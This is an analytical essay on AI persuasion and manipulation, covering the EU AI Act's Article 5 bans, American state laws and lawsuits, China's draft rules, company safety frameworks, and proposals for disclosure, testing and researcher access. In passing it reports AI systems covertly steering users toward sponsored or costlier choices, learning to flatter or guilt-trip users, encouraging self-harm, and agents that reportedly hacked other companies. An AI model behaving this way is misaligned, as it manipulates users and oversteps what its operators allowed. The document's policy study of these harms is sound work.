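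A shift of half a point would have changed the result in Wisconsin in 2016. Simon and Altay describe one experiment large enough to look for small effects, which tested an eight-month social media advertising campaign aimed at 2 million persuadable voters. The campaign did affect turnout, but much less than commentators often assume.

The quiet elections of 2024 are therefore good evidence against the catastrophe that some people predicted, but they don't rule out the possibility that AI had enough effect to decide a close race. That doesn't much help the people raising the alarm, because we have no reason to believe in an effect just because it would be too small to detect.

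### Who gains from the claims

Vicary profited from making persuasion look powerful, while the tobacco companies profited from making it look weak. AI companies have reasons to do both, because a product that looks powerful attracts customers and investors, and looking harmless helps them avoid lawsuits and regulation.

Tadepalli quotes two company leaders who expect AI to be very persuasive. In October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it had superhuman general intelligence. Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, wrote in October 2026 that super-persuasive AI would win over many people and that he might be one of them. Both men know a lot about the technology, but their companies also sell it. Simon and Altay point out that earlier claims about social media's power over its users probably made the platforms more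 attractive to advertisers.

Alarm may also help large companies compete with small ones. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that fear of catastrophe supports expensive licensing and compliance rules, which established laboratories can afford more easily. If following the rules costs $5 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and half for one that takes in $10 million. This gives large companies a reason to favour such rules, but it doesn't show that the danger is invented.

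Reassuring claims need the same scrutiny. OpenAI has reported covert operations that achieved very little, but the operators were using its own product. Anthropic's study of analysts who followed its agent is harder to classify, because it is embarrassing for a company that wants to seem harmless but also makes the agent look powerful and the company honest. Guessing at motives doesn't help much in judging the result, and the coin flips are a better reason to believe it.

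Academics and politicians, like companies, have something to gain. Simon and Altay note that bold claims bring academics media coverage and funding, and that politicians want to be seen doing something about a new technology. Sceptics also have reputations to protect. Mercier told 80,000 Hours that he was happy not to be worried about AI, and admitted that he didn't know much about language models.

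A statement is usually more informative when it goes against the speaker's earlier position. In September 2026 Simon wrote that five years earlier he would have been pretty sceptical that chatbots could beat seasoned campaigners at raising money. He still expects the need to get people's attention to limit chatbots' influence, but he now accepts that they can be very persuasive once people are listening.

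A company has the most control over its press releases. It has less control over an experiment if it publishes the plan in advance and lets outsiders check the data, but it still chooses which experiments to run. For example, if it never tests whether its chatbot makes lonely users more dependent, it will have no evidence of that harm to publish.

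## Rules on AI manipulation and the proof they require

Europe's broadcasting ban on subliminal advertising applies whether or not a hidden message works. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, prohibits subliminal techniques only when they are likely to distort someone's decision and cause serious harm. Lawmakers in the United States and China have paid more attention to chatbots that act as friends or partners. These rules require very different kinds of proof, and some of it is hard to get.

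### What Article 5 prohibits

The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, lists nine practices that Article 5 of the law bans. Two of them concern manipulation, and those bans have applied since February 2025. Authorities began enforcing them on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). A violation can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

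The most detailed explanation of the AI Act's bans is *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from February 2025. Justine Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the guidelines are not binding, so a court could read the law differently.

For the ban in Article 5(1)(a) to apply, the AI system must first use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The Commission counts flashed images and inaudible sounds as subliminal, along with misdirection, which draws people's attention to one thing so that they miss another. A manipulative technique aims to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, and a deceptive one presents false or misleading information. A technique can count even if no human intended it, because a chatbot can learn manipulative behaviour in training. Ordinary mistakes usually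 don't count if the company has warned users and taken precautions.

The technique must also have the aim or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. Here the Commission borrows from consumer law, under which an authority only has to show that a practice is likely to change an average person's decision, without finding customers who changed their minds.

The distortion must work by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they choose something they otherwise wouldn't have. In the Commission's view, being informed includes understanding how the AI system might affect one's own behaviour. By that standard, the analysts in Anthropic's experiment were not fully informed, because they didn't know that a coin flip had chosen Claude's side.

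Finally, the decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Regulators should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises are too minor to count, but the Commission's examples of serious harm include a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and contributes to suicidal behaviour.

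Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Like point (a), it requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but it doesn't require proof of an impaired decision, since these groups may already be less able to protect themselves. The Commission's examples include a toy that rewards children for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects, and advertisements for predatory loans aimed at people in poor postcodes. The list of vulnerabilities doesn't include loneliness, though exploiting it could fall under point (a). It doesn't include wealth either, so point (b) wouldn't cover the agents that chose more expensive flights for richer users.

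### A useless flash and a secret salesman

An AI video tool could flash a brand name for a few milliseconds without leading anyone to buy anything, while an AI assistant could secretly steer people towards products whose sellers have paid for it to do so.

| What a regulator must show | Flash with no effect | Assistant that steers people to sponsored books | Assistant that steers people to an overpriced mortgage |
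|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Doubtful | Probably | Probably |
| Distorted behaviour | Perhaps the aim, but not the effect | Probably | Probably |
| Impaired decision | No | Probably | Probably |
| Significant harm | No | No | Probably |
| Banned by Article 5(1)(a)? | No | Probably not | Probably |

The flash may not count as a subliminal technique, because the Commission describes such techniques as capable of influencing behaviour. Even if the advertiser's intention were enough to show an "aim", the flash has not changed anyone's decision or caused harm. The same flash in a television commercial would break the European broadcasting rule.

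The Commission takes subliminal influence more seriously than the experiments justify. Its examples include a chatbot that flashes visual cues to push people into very harmful financial decisions and a system that uses subliminal techniques to teach foreign languages faster. Nothing in the research since 1960 suggests that either would work. The examples do little legal harm, since a regulator would still have to show a likely effect, but they may encourage people to keep believing in subliminal influence.

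The bookseller is a more realistic case. The experiment by Salvi and colleagues is good evidence that a chatbot can secretly distort readers' choices, but a reader who ends up with a slightly less suitable book loses very little.

Article 5 probably doesn't apply to an assistant that costs 10 million people €5 each, even though the total loss is €50 million. The Commission considers how many people a practice harms, but it also writes that the effect on each individual should always be significant. European consumer law fits this case better because it has no threshold of significant harm. It already requires online search services to disclose when a seller has paid for a higher place in the results.

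A mortgage is different because one bad choice can be expensive. On a €300,000 loan, half a percentage point of extra interest comes to about €1,500 in the first year. The chatbot could steer the customer exactly as it did with the books, but doing so would now probably be illegal.

### Is "subliminal" the wrong target?

The Commission's first draft, from 2021, was much narrower. It covered only subliminal techniques and the exploitation of a few vulnerable groups, and only where they caused physical or psychological harm. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that the draft also required intent, since the system had to use the technique "in order to" distort behaviour. The overpriced mortgage would have been legal under this draft unless it also harmed the borrower physically or psychologically.

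Cohen (2023), in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the draft was aimed at the wrong thing, because manipulation depends on hiding the intention to influence someone, not necessarily the message. A ban on invisible messages would not cover, for example, a tobacco company that pays social media stars to have its products in their pictures. Teenagers can see the cigarettes but don't realise that they are looking at an advertisement.

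Cohen also expected subliminal techniques to be hard to prove in court. Evidence that they change behaviour is mixed, and once someone has noticed a message it is arguably no longer subliminal. The second difficulty seems exaggerated, because a word that an inspector finds by pausing the video is still invisible to people who watch at normal speed. Proving an effect is difficult, though, and *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) adds that a subliminal technique is even harder to establish with a chatbot, because users can read everything it writes.

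*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), by Matija Franklin and colleagues, similarly favours a broad definition of subliminal techniques, because people can notice a message and still be manipulated by it.

The final law addresses much of this. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says the European Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive techniques to the ban, which now applies even without intent. Cohen's tobacco example would count as a hidden influence under the wider wording if an AI system were behind it, but a regulator would still have to prove the harm.

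Cohen's positive claim, that the real danger of AI lay in finding and exploiting each person's weaknesses, has held up less well. In the later British experiments, personal information added very little to a chatbot's effect. Those experiments were about politics, and weaknesses such as a gambling habit might matter more in other settings. So far, though, there is better evidence for the power of one-sided information than for that of psychological profiles.

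The harm threshold is now the more serious limitation. A voter who believes a chatbot's lie about a candidate hasn't lost money or become ill, even if the lie decides an election. The Commission mentions damage to democracy, but mainly as something that can accompany harm to individuals. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) also criticises the law for missing answers that are accurate but misleading. The paper is right that such answers will often fall below the harm threshold, but it is wrong to say that the ban requires intent. The Commission cites a European court ruling that accurate information can mislead consumers if a company presents it in a distorting way.

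The EU doesn't always require proof of harm. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The wording quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) contains no such requirement. Lawmakers evidently decided that making such an image is wrong in itself, as one might also say of secretly flashing a slogan at someone.

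Nobody yet knows how strictly authorities will apply the manipulation ban. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) dates the Act's first test to October, and that test did not concern persuasion. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other companies, and that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered such incidents.

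### American laws and lawsuits

The United States has no federal version of Article 5. Texas comes closest with a law in force since January 2026. Its section on "manipulation of human behavior" prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, so a company whose chatbot encourages self-harm by accident doesn't violate that section.

Other states regulate particular products. New York requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind people at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human. California has similar rules, with extra protection for minors, and lets people sue if a violation harms them. An earlier version of the California bill would also have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep chatting. Legislators removed that restriction, which dealt most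 directly with manipulative design, and kept the rules that are easy to check.

Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots fits the evidence on hidden salesmanship more closely. It requires a chatbot that recommends a product to label the recommendation as an advertisement and disclose who is paying for it.

General consumer law may prove more important than any of these. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a claim or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. Since 1983 its standard for deception hasn't required proof of intent, so it is easier to meet than the one its lawyer described in 1981, when the worry was subliminal advertising. An assistant that conceals a seller's payment would probably meet the current standard.

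State attorneys general have used consumer law as well. Eight sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida did so in June, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and sometimes assisted with suicide or failed to discourage it. OpenAI answers that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". Private plaintiffs have filed more than a dozen suits alleging harm to individuals.

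Lawsuits over chatbots need different evidence depending on what they allege. A family that sues over a death has to show that the chatbot contributed to it, which was also a central problem for the families in the Judas Priest trial. A state that sues over misleading safety claims can compare what the company told the public with what it knew. The state could win even if nobody can establish how many users the chatbot harmed. But a company that promised nothing about safety would be harder to sue for deception.

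The constitutional protection of free speech limits all of these rules. The judge in the Judas Priest case could deny protection to hidden words because listeners had no chance to answer them, but anyone can read and answer a chatbot's words. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case about a 14-year-old's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the output of the Character.AI chatbot as protected speech. The parties later agreed to settle, so no higher court ruled in the case.

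American law gives misleading advertising little protection, and the government can usually require sellers to disclose plain facts. Political speech has much stronger protection, and in October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes. A state could therefore regulate an AI assistant that secretly sells mortgages far more easily than one that argues for a candidate.

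### China's draft rules for human-like AI

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI that imitates a human personality. The draft would prohibit emotional manipulation and services designed to replace users' social lives or make them dependent. Users would get a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and a person would have to take over the conversation if a user mentioned suicide. Minors would need a guardian's consent to use a chatbot for emotional companionship.

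The draft takes dependence more seriously than American laws do, and it lets regulators act without proof of individual harm. But it also bans content that endangers national security or spreads rumours, and the government would decide which content does. A state that can punish "manipulation" without proving harm can also apply that label to arguments it dislikes.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise

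OpenAI and Google DeepMind have moved in opposite directions on persuasion. In December 2023, OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, listed persuasion as one of four risks to track. The company removed persuasion from the list in April 2025 and said it would deal with it through other measures, such as investigating misuse and forbidding customers to use its products for political campaigning. Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its framework in September 2025. The threshold for this risk is a model that someone could use to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale.

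OpenAI's decision is defensible, since persuasion is hardly comparable to a biological weapon and much of it is useful. But rules for customers don't help when the model itself has learned to flatter people or keep them talking. DeepMind's threshold could miss this behavior too, because the harm might build up slowly across many separate conversations. DeepMind has at least tested its models for manipulation, in the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues.

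Both frameworks are voluntary, and OpenAI's change shows how easily a company can revise one. EU law, however, requires providers of the most advanced models to address the risk of harmful manipulation, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply, lists harmful manipulation as one of four main risks, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. OpenAI has signed the code, so it has to assess manipulation for Europe even though its own framework no longer tracks it.

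### Intent, technique, effect or harm

A rule against AI manipulation can depend on what a company intended, what its system did, how much people changed or how badly they suffered. Each choice makes some cases easy to prove and leaves others outside the rule.

| Trigger | What someone must prove | What it misses | Useful persuasion it might catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | What the company or customer wanted | Habits that a model learned by itself | Almost none if the intent must be to harm, but any health campaign if wanting to persuade is enough |
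| Technique | That the system used a listed method | New methods, and one-sided but honest advice | A frightening but true warning about smoking |
| Measured effect | A change compared with a control group | Attempts that fail, and small or slow effects | A chatbot that talks people out of false beliefs |
| Harm | Serious damage and its cause | Small losses spread over many people | Sound medical advice that happens to turn out badly |

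Companies rarely write down that they want to manipulate people, though hidden instructions to a chatbot can come close. In the book experiment, the persuasive chatbot's instructions would have made its purpose clear to anyone who read them. Intent is much harder to find when a company only rewards a model for long conversations and the model learns, without being instructed, to use guilt to prolong them.

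Rules about technique are the easiest to enforce, which is a large part of their appeal. They work best when honest persuaders don't need the technique, as with subliminal slogans. Honest advisers could also easily comply with a ban on concealing who paid for a recommendation. But a ban on "emotional appeals" would badly damage public health, because a doctor may have good reason to frighten a heavy smoker.

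Researchers can now measure how much a chatbot changes people's beliefs, but a legal limit on the size of that effect would not cleanly separate conversations that promote conspiracy theories from those that argue against them. The chatbot tested by Costello and colleagues did both about equally well, and the two kinds of conversation differed in whether the arguments were true.

Harm is the best guide to which cases matter, but proof often arrives late. It is also possible to define harm so loosely that useful advice gets caught. The Commission avoids this in its example of a therapeutic chatbot that helps people stop smoking. Withdrawal is unpleasant, but the discomfort is temporary and the benefit to health outweighs it. (The chatbot supposedly does this with subliminal techniques, so the danger to smokers is mainly that it wouldn't work.)

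Article 5(1)(a) requires proof of four elements, which protects useful persuasion but makes violations hard to prove. If a regulator could establish each element in 80% of the cases that deserve punishment, and success on one didn't affect the others, it would win only about 41% of those cases (0.8⁴). The elements overlap in practice, so the true figure would be higher, but every added element lets some guilty companies escape. That is reasonable when the penalty is a €35 million fine, but less so when the regulator only wants to order a company to disclose a payment.

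### Disclosing who paid

The usual proposal for commercial influence is to label it. In the book experiment, labels and a warning did little to change what people chose. A company could therefore label its persuasion, continue much as before, and use the label as a defence against complaints. Customers still have a right to know who is paying their adviser, but disclosure alone probably won't protect them.

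The same experiment suggests a stricter rule. Most of the chatbot's influence came from its instructions to persuade, not from the order it showed the books in. Lawmakers could let sellers buy a place in a list but bar them from influencing what the assistant says about their products. Inspectors could enforce this by checking contracts and hidden instructions, without measuring anyone's beliefs.

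A rule on paid recommendations would be harder to enforce if a company trained a preference for the seller's products into the model, because inspectors would have no instruction to read and would need to compare recommendations over many conversations. The rule also wouldn't stop an assistant from favouring its own maker's products, since no outside seller pays for that.

The EU's new duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI helps with a different problem, impersonation. Most people who use an assistant already know that it is an AI, and telling them its goal seems to protect them better.

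### Making companies test

A duty to test would produce evidence that hardly any outsider can collect now. A company could randomly vary which option its assistant favours, as Anthropic did with the analysts, and count how many users choose it. Detecting a shift of three points on an opinion scale takes about 1,100 people in each group. Paying everyone in both groups £12 an hour for 15 minutes would cost £6,600, which is trivial for a large AI company.

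However, the company would choose the test. It could study a five-minute chat about taxes and never look at what happens to lonely users after six months. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* partly addresses this by stating that signatories' tests should have enough participants to detect an effect, control for other explanations, and resemble real use closely enough for the results to apply to it.

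The code also has an exemption that lets a company compare a new model with a "safe reference model", and a model that was on sale before the code appeared in July 2025 can qualify. GPT-4o was on sale by then, and in experiments it shifted people's opinions considerably. Companies can't use a reference model if they have good reason to think its risks are unacceptable, but a model's age is weak evidence that it is safe.

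Testing could also help companies make their models more persuasive, because a firm that measures which answers change people's minds has the data it would need to train such a model. A sensible rule would forbid using test results for this training, though outsiders would find violations hard to detect.

### Letting researchers in

Laboratory experiments can't show how often ordinary assistants steer people, or what happens to users who talk to a companion every night. Companies have much of this information. The code, reprinted in *AI Act Documents*, requires them to report serious incidents within 10 days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to someone's mental or physical health. These reports will help identify problems, but like other collections of cases, they can't show how many of the harms would have happened anyway.

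Independent researchers could answer that question if they could compare users of different versions of a product. European law already gives approved researchers access to some data from the largest online platforms. A similar rule for widely used chatbots would fill the biggest gap in the evidence.

To protect privacy, researchers shouldn't get copies of people's conversations with chatbots. People tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell a friend, and Cambridge Analytica got its data on 30 million people from an academic. Researchers could instead send their analysis to the company and receive only totals, with an independent auditor checking that the company ran it honestly. This would be slower and would make some studies impossible, but it would avoid creating another dataset like Cambridge Analytica's.

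### Protecting minors

Nearly all the persuasion experiments used adults, so the case for protecting children depends on other reasons. Children have less experience of being misled, companion apps can reach them every day, and tobacco advertising shows that influence on young people can last for decades. It would also be unethical to test the most harmful kinds of manipulation on them. Lawmakers therefore have good reason to accept weaker evidence for rules that protect children than for rules that protect adults.

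Some rules address the problem poorly. California requires companion chatbots to remind known minors to take a break at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. A child who chats for two hours every evening, or 730 hours a year, might never see that reminder. A rule restricting chatbots from guilt-tripping users who want to leave would address the problem more directly, and an inspector could test compliance by saying goodbye to the chatbot a thousand times and checking its replies.

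The main drawback is age verification. To find out who is a child, a company may have to collect identity documents or face scans from adults too. Strict limits could also cut off teenagers who ask a chatbot about abuse or sexuality because they can't ask their parents. Safer default settings for everyone would avoid some of these problems, since adults could change them and children wouldn't have to prove anything.

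### Giving rules an expiry date

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive data, people may suffer in the meantime. The obvious compromise is to act early and set a date for reviewing the measure. The American notice against subliminal broadcasting was still in the federal rulebook 51 years after the FCC issued it, and nobody had ever been required to show that it was useful.

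When a law expires automatically, companies can delay compliance and lobby for it to lapse. Protection could then disappear because a parliament was busy, without any new evidence. It would be better to keep the rule in force and require a public decision about it on a fixed date. The AI Act already obliges the Commission to consider every year whether the list of banned practices needs changing, and the EU has added one practice since 2024.

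Such reviews will be useful only if lawmakers decide in advance what they want to learn. For a rule that requires "Sponsored" labels, they could commission an experiment within three years on real purchases, including some of bad products, and state beforehand how much the labels would have to reduce purchases to be kept as they are. If the labels did almost nothing, lawmakers could then ban paid persuasion in the assistant's answers.
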